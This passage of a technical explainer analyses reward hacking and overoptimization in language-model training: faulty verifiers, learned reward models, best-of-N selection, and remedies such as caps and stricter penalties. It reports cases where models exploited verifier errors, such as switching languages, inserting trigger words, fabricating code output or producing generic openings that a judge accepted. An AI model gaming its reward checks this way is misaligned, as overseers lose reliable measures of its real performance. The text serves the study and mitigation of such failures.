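The fourth row is also a fixed error, but it did almost no harm because the models learned to write correct answers without the mark. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

The J condition assumes that a and b are the same for every answer. If they vary, a right answer still earns the highest average reward as long as, among the answers the model can write, some right answer passes more often than every wrong one. A verifier that rejects answers in English can still meet this condition, because right answers in Chinese pass. The condition fails if the verifier accepts any answer containing "Certainly", because a wrong answer with that word always passes.

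Near misses and "Certainly" led to a plateau. With near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every answer after about 50 steps, so the groups no longer contained any differences to learn from. The models kept what they had learned by then. "Python" did more damage because the models began to write code and make up its output, rather than simply adding the word to their usual answers.

Whether a verifier's mistake leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on how often the model already writes the phrase that triggers it and on whether answers containing that phrase tend to be right. Egashira and colleagues measured this by training OLMo once for each of 51 three-word phrases. Answers containing "reason step by" were somewhat worse than average, as were answers containing "let me verify". Before training, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it reduced the final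 accuracy to 2% because the model began repeating the prompt. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and when it was rewarded the final accuracy was 89%, because the model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, particularly OLMo. Mistakes on one side seem to push a model steadily toward answers that are too high or too low.

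Adding fresh noise to a fixed error can make it less harmful. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly normal. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen got worse before starting to recover after about 100 steps. This happened because writing "python" earned about 0.8 per answer, which is far more than a model earns early in training by trying to solve the problems, but less than a right answer earns. If the verifier always accepts the word, solving the problems never earns more.

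### Error rates measured before training

Real verifiers can meet the J condition and still make mistakes that a model can exploit. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how many wrong answers three kinds of verifier catch. Public tests for code caught 82–91%, constraint checks for logic puzzles 35–56%, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems only 9–13%. Because the self-checking model rarely rejected right answers, its J was positive, at roughly 0.1. If its errors were independent on each check, that J would make training very slow but would not push the model in the wrong direction. But a model that checks its own work will probably accept the same mistakes every time.

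The paper's remedy is to learn only from rejections. This resembles the forward weighting with b = 0, which gives accepted answers a weight of 0 and rejected ones −1. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is then neither directly rewarded nor penalized, but it can still become more common as training makes rejected answers less likely.

Plesner and colleagues' results show how much the kind of mistake matters. Besides random noise, they tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87.1%, versus 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the judge's ratings kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the curves don't show which mistakes the model exploited. But the paper's conclusion that an imperfect verifier is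 good enough applies to mistakes that are redrawn each time, and they say their controlled experiments did not cover persistent blind spots.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their review is only partly independent support, because it takes the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. It adds examples from verifiers that nobody had made faulty on purpose. One language-model judge accepted generic openings, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, incomplete tests for Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Those tests also made the same errors every time, but the model did not learn to exploit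 them in 800 training steps.

The distinction does not explain every result. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 55% of the problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 training studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance for noise may be specific to that family.

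Developers who cannot run a perfect verifier on every answer may still be able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. For the mistakes that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to restore normal learning, with some delay. With the trigger "python", using it on one step in two prevented a collapse, but using it much less often only slowed the collapse. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the perfect one.

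## Training against a learned reward model

Developers can use a verifier only where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. No program can check whether a summary is helpful or a story is good. For such tasks, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors are consistent and the language model can learn to exploit them.

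### From comparisons to scores

Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, if answers A and B have scores U_A and U_B, a labeller prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(U_B − U_A)).

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the network gives a 73% probability that the labeller prefers it, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Developers adjust the network to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers therefore often shift the scores so that the initial policy's answers average zero.

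The pairs of answers used to train a reward model usually come from the policy that developers are about to train. With enough data and a flexible enough network, answers that the reward model predicts will win 73% of their comparisons do win about 73%. A reward model is therefore closer to the pumpkin buyer's relabelled dial than to the original scale. Its scores are roughly calibrated for the initial policy's answers, but they would be calibrated for other answers only by luck.

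The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update to the policy small. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it out, an answer y earns

U(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the initial one. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's answers, this gives the familiar KL-penalized objective.

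### The gold reward model

Having people judge a policy's answers at every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score corresponds to V, and the proxy score to U.

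The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL. They fitted one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning, each with its own α and β:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
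| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last three rows follow from the formulas. (The paper labels its predicted best-of-N peak scores α/(2β), but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats (N ≈ 1,400), with a gain of 1.25. Doubling β halves that gain and lowers the best N to about 12. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

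With larger proxies, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning barely changed. More comparisons also helped, but no simple formula described how much. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

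Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that do not affect its score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached a KL of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

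Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect judge too, and the experiment cannot measure the harm from errors in the labels.

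### Why the gold score falls

When the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not normally fall. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as regressional failure. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, because the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

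Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline, even if they were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

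They also searched directly for high-scoring text, using a method others had developed for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The best text they found was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Restricting Llama to the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its texts would use the same KL and raise the average reward far more. The search therefore found nothing like the rare, enormous rewards that make a KL penalty useless.

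Kwa and colleagues therefore attributed Gao's decline to errors that depend on true value. This is plausible, but the measurements leave room for other explanations:

- Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.
- A sample of 16,000 texts says little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and Gao and colleagues searched through up to 60,000 answers per prompt. The direct search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts.
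- The reward models were different. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones did not.

Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed, but this finding comes from prompts like those in the models' training data. It may not hold during optimization, which moves the policy away from familiar answers.

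### How a policy leaves its reward model behind

Answer length is a simple example. Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Suppose the lengths of the initial policy's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30. An answer's true value is 4ℓ − ℓ², where ℓ is its length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 200 words. Nearly all of the initial answers are shorter than that, so a reward model that can fit only a straight line will add 2 points for every extra 100 words. It will misrank only about one in 800,000 pairs of the initial policy's answers.

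Now train the policy on this reward model with a KL penalty. At distance d, the average answer is about 42d words longer, the average score is 0.85d higher, and the average true value has risen by

0.85d − 0.18d² = d(0.85 − 0.18d).

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-N curve. α equals the slope of the proxy score, so regressional failure causes no loss. β comes entirely from the curvature that the straight line misses. True value peaks at 5.6 nats, returns to its starting level at 22 nats and keeps falling. The scores are normally distributed throughout, so testing their tails would reveal no problem, even though the error depends on true value. Gao's explanation and Kwa's can therefore both be right.

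More comparisons of the initial policy's answers would not help, because the line already fits them as well as a line can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the initial policy's answers usually differs from the one that best fits the trained policy's. Training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

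The decline in true value under best-of-N shows that Gao's proxies were miscalibrated on some prompts, where the initial policy's highest-scoring answers were worse on average than answers with slightly lower scores. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so for a given prompt it does not favour any answer over others with the same score. If average true value rose with the score at every level, a longer search could not lower the average true value of the chosen answers. A reward model can easily misjudge the highest-scoring answers because its training data contain so few of them.

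Reinforcement learning can also change which answers a policy writes at a given score. Suppose half of the answers scoring 2 are well argued and the other half are just confidently worded. If the confident ones are easier to learn, the policy may end up writing only those. A score of 2 then overstates their value, even though the reward model was calibrated at that score before training.

### When the policy runs into a limit

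True value can fall even if the proxy is equally accurate everywhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward at each step. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides, because an agent can take only one action at a time.

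Suppose a cleaning robot can vacuum for up to an hour a day and polish for up to an hour. The proxy gives 2 points per hour of vacuuming and 1 per hour of polishing. The true reward, which is the value to the owner, is also 2 points per hour of vacuuming, but −1 per hour of polishing because polishing scratches the floor. If training always makes the change that raises the proxy fastest, vacuuming increases twice as fast as polishing. When vacuuming reaches its one-hour limit, the robot polishes for half an hour, and the true reward has risen from 0 to 1.5. After that, training can raise the proxy only by increasing polishing to its own one-hour limit, which lowers the true reward to 1.

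Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the angle between the proxy's weight vector and the true one is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's weight vector raises the proxy, per unit of distance, by cos φ times that vector's length. The true weight vector could be at an angle of φ + θ to the step, so the step might lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently once cos φ falls below sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of its weight vector. For the robot, θ is 53°, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit until vacuuming reaches its limit and 1 per unit afterwards, so the rule stops training at the limit.

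In 30,400 tests on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it has to prevent a decline in every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that further training would have increased. Developers would also need to know θ, and the frequencies are hard to estimate in large environments.

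### Why equally accurate reward models give different policies

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons where it agrees with the labeller. If true values and errors were independent and normal, accuracy would determine how much of a policy's apparent gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive this relationship and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. With accuracy A, the real share of the gain is

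sin²(π(A − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about 90% is. All reward models with the same accuracy should then do equally well.

To test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing it, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they measured the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. Accuracy predicted this fraction only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to different results.

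Some pairs of proxy and gold models also departed from the regressional prediction. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N. With another, which Wen and colleagues had trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy. Regressional failure seems to explain the first case, but the second needs an additional explanation.

A reward model's accuracy counts every ranking mistake equally, but a mistake matters more if it affects answers that training will make common. For PPO, the most useful test pairs compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one. For best-of-N, which changes the policy less, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking mistakes are harmless or even helpful in training, and proposes measures of accuracy that account for this. These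 usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, though the correlation is sometimes still weak.

### Later experiments

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

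*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that act as judges by writing out a verdict. The task was creative writing, and the gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on stories that Reddit users had voted on. During training, smaller judges compared fresh pairs of the policy's stories, and the policy learned from their verdicts by DPO. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding, the policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy that learned from an untrained judge of the same size was rated 542.

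At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings. This extends Wen's finding to a new kind of reward model, but the gold model also answered immediately and was trained the same way as those judges, so their shared tendencies may have influenced the result. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

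Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, no method can raise average true value by more than

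σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain from best-of-N closely followed √log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. These gains are measured at the best N in hindsight, and developers without a gold model would have to guess that N.

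The theory also explains only part of what Gao and colleagues saw. It explains why gains stop, but not why the true value then declines. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy score equal to an answer's expected true value given all the comparisons. Optimizing such a calibrated proxy harder can never lower the average true value, so the decline requires a reward model that has learned something false.

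Gao's main result has therefore held up with larger models, different training methods and new kinds of judge, though the decline does not always occur. It is less clear how well the curves reflect human preferences, because the final judge in all of these experiments was another model.

### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and stricter penalties

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In the length example, once the policy writes answers of about 200 words, new comparisons would show that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

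Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models. After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. As predicted, the improvements became smaller with each round. They levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the initial policy each time. When training continued from the latest policy, a badly overoptimized policy often failed to recover. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted the reward model to the policy's current answers after every pass through the training prompts, and found that the policy improved faster.

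Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased and their errors are independent, the gap between the trained policy's true value and the best achievable value shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. In practice, reward models tend to share flaws. In the length example, every straight-line model would overrate long answers in the same way. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better if their members differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning, but even then all members share some failures.

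Other researchers have replaced the KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) attributes overoptimization to comparisons that do not cover the answers a policy moves toward, and argues that KL is too weak to keep the policy away from those answers. It proposes the chi-squared divergence, which equals e^D − 1, where D is the Rényi divergence of order 2 described earlier. Like D, the chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when rare answers become common. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that a mixed form of this penalty reduces overoptimization more than KL does.

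The length example shows why a stricter penalty might help. Lowering β from 0.12 to 0.00012 raises the average length only from 138 to 206 words with a chi-squared penalty, but would multiply the number of added words by 1,000 with a KL penalty. The reward model is equally wrong about long answers in both cases, but a poor choice of β does much less damage under the chi-squared penalty.

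## Choosing the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Developers can freeze the policy and use a reward model only to choose the best of N answers, instead of training the policy against it. The candidates come from the same distribution however large N is, so best-of-N is much easier to analyse than training. A single curve determines how good the chosen answers are at every N, and developers can measure most of it if they can label a sample of answers.

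### How the value of the chosen answer depends on N

Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u, meaning those that outscore a fraction u of the policy's answers to the same prompt. Let V(N) be the average true value of the answer that best-of-N returns. As with the pumpkins, the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging Q(u) with this density gives

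V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to come from the top of the reward model's ranking. At N = 64, it comes from the top-scoring 1% of answers 47% of the time.

Suppose that an answer at quantile u of the reward model's scores is right with probability u, except that the top 2% are all wrong. The highest-scoring of 7 answers is then right 74% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 64 is right only 26% of the time, compared with 48% for a random answer. Without the faulty 2%, the highest-scoring of 64 would be right 98% of the time. The fault barely affects the usual test of a reward model, the share of right–wrong pairs it ranks correctly, which falls only from 83% to 80%.

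An extra answer changes the outcome only if it beats the best of the first N, and it then moves the choice to a higher quantile. A rise or fall in Q at quantile u matters if the old best is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new answer is above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up these changes gives

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight u^N(1 − u) is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is greatest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a 101st answer depends mainly on Q near the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, developers can stop at the first N where another answer no longer helps, because no larger N will do better.

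Developers can estimate V(N) for every N up to K from a single pool of K labelled answers to a prompt. The answer ranked j-th from the bottom of the pool is the highest-ranked in a random subset of N answers with probability (j − 1 choose N − 1)/(K choose N). Averaging the labels with these probabilities as weights gives an unbiased estimate of V(N).

Developers can't use the pool to certify any larger N. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true values. Suppose the faulty region in the example covered the top 0.01% of answers instead of the top 2%. Developers with 64 answers per prompt would lose at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy and would see it still rising at 98%. But at N = 100,000, almost every chosen answer would be wrong.

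### When wrong answers have more variable scores

When answers are either right or wrong, the odds that an answer with score s is right equal the overall odds times the density of s among right answers divided by its density among wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) therefore treats best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one answer to two helps exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. When N is large, the chance of picking a right answer depends only on the upper tails of the two groups' scores.

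Suppose both groups' scores are normal, and right answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). Accuracy then rises and later falls, as it does with a rater who is erratic about bad plans. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n\* is about 7. If half of all answers are right, accuracy peaks at about 65% with N = 5, then falls to 45% at N = 100 and 21% at N = 1,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2 instead, n\* would be about 270,000, and few developers would ever sample that many answers.

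Even when right answers have the advantage in the tail, a reward model benefits much less from extra answers than a perfect verifier does. A perfect verifier fails only if all N answers are wrong. If 5% of answers are right, that happens 0.6% of the time with 100 answers and about 0.004% with 200. Gui and colleagues show that when a reward model's errors are normally distributed with equal spread, its failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

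### A test on 65 pairings of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general academic questions, short Python programs and instruction following. They used a public collection with 32 labelled answers per prompt, written by four policies from 2024. For each pairing of task and reward model, they compared the correctness of the four top-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four were worse than average in six pairings, all involving Python programs.

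| Reward model, on Python programs | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

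The table fits the rule for going from one answer to two. The four models that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly did harm at N = 2, while the other two helped at N = 2 and did harm at larger N. The harm was statistically clear for Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling, and developers using any of these three would have done better to pick a program at random. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The results for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

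The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, document the function and come with an explanation outside the code. The outcome also depended on which model generated the programs. Eurus's top four were 13.0 points better than average when the programs came from Llama-3-8B and 12.7 points worse when they came from Claude 3 Haiku. An N that is safe for one policy may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same task and reward model.

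In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, choosing from more answers never lowered correctness by a statistically significant amount. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer, correctness on the harder problems peaked when choosing from 4 answers and was 6.0 points lower when choosing from 256. The unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused this decline. The answer-only test put the answer where a user's message normally goes, and the decline was not significant when "[Question omitted]" filled the question's usual place.

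These results are milder than the decline in Gao's experiments, but they cover much shorter searches. By the argument about finite pools, they are not evidence about what happens for N above 32 or 256.

### Capping N

Developers with labelled answers can limit N. Gui and colleagues split each task's prompts in two. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they chose the N that worked best there and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. The caps raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairings and 9.2 points across the six with bad tails.

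They also tested which measures predict where a cap will help, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random case where the cap helped ranks higher on a measure than a random case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The correctness of the top four answers had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the top scores, which developers can compute without labels, had an AUC of only 0.355. Caps clearly helped in nine of the 130 cases, eight of them on Python programs, so these figures mostly show how well each measure identifies the Python task. Ranking accuracy can miss a bad tail in principle, as the 2% example shows, but in these data the models with bad tails were also poor at ranking overall.

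Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the best N instead of trying several. They call it the hacking threshold, the point beyond which true value falls although the score and the KL divergence keep rising. Differentiating the quantile identity with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

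In the 2% example the solution is N = 6.55, which rounds to the correct answer, 7. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both scores and true values. It converts the scores to quantiles and solves this equation, or a similar one for two gentler ways of choosing:

- In soft best-of-N, developers draw N answers and choose one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). If λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far this method moves the policy in KL divergence.
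- In Best-of-Poisson, they draw the number of answers itself at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keep the highest-scoring answer. The winner's quantile then has density (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)). If scores are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized optimum with the same average score.

Best-of-Poisson raises the score efficiently, but it protects against errors in the score only if μ is chosen well. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Where true value rose and then fell, all three tuned methods avoided the decline. Where the small model's scores disagreed with the large one's throughout, the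 best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true value has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is false as stated. Suppose 20% of answers in the bottom half of the ranking are right, 80% between the 50th and 95th percentiles, 20% between the 95th and 99.9th, and all above that. Accuracy then rises from 47% at N = 1 to 65% at N = 4, falls to 27% at N = 70 and reaches 71% at N = 1,000. The equation has solutions near both the first peak and the trough, and HedgeTune could return either. Gui and colleagues' version of the theorem avoids this problem by requiring Q to have a single peak. They point out that an average over easy and hard prompts can have several peaks, so developers should plot the estimated curve before relying on the equation.

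### Pessimism with a χ² penalty

A cap on N has to do two jobs. N must be large enough for the candidates to include a good answer, and small enough to keep rare errors from winning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two by using the chi-squared divergence, χ², the stricter penalty that other researchers have proposed for training. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier for heavy-tailed errors can be written as

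rise in average error ≤ √(χ² · variance of the error),

where the variance is that of the original policy's answers. For best-of-N without ties, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 therefore raises the largest possible average error from 7 standard deviations to 71, although it adds less than five nats of KL.

Huang and colleagues use a closely related bound, √((1 + χ²) · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's ordinary answers. They compare the chosen answer with those of a better target policy. C is the average, over the target's answers, of how many times more likely the target is to give an answer than the original policy is. If 5% of the original policy's answers are right, and the target gives only those answers in the same proportions, C is 20. No method can guarantee a loss relative to the target below √(Cε²)/4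 for every reward model with that error. With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, this limit is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Best-of-N does not always reach this limit, even with the best N. Its loss is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

where R is the maximum reward. The first term falls with N, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as before, including one that the reward model badly overrates. At the best N, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms. A reward model with one eighth of the error therefore reduces the guaranteed loss only to a quarter, whereas the limit for all methods falls to an eighth. Huang and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for best-of-N in some problems.

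Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by

w = max(0, (U − λ)/β),

where U is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the average weight equal to 1. If four equally common answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2, then λ is 0.4. The method chooses the top answer 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time and the other two never. It works as follows:

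1. Draw N answers, score them and solve for λ.
2. Draw up to N more answers and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or a spare one if none passes.

A larger N brings the result closer to the same target distribution, but doesn't make the choice greedier. The target distribution makes no answer more than M times as likely as it was under the policy, where M is at most R/β + 1. With a maximum reward of 1 and a β of 0.2, M is at most 6, so an answer that the policy writes once in a million times stays very rare however high its score. Drawing at random from the top tenth of the options limits rare answers in the same way.

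With β = ε/√C, the loss is at most a constant times √(Cε²), which matches the limit for all methods. Developers don't know ε or C, so they have to tune β. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", meaning that its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. True value can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains.

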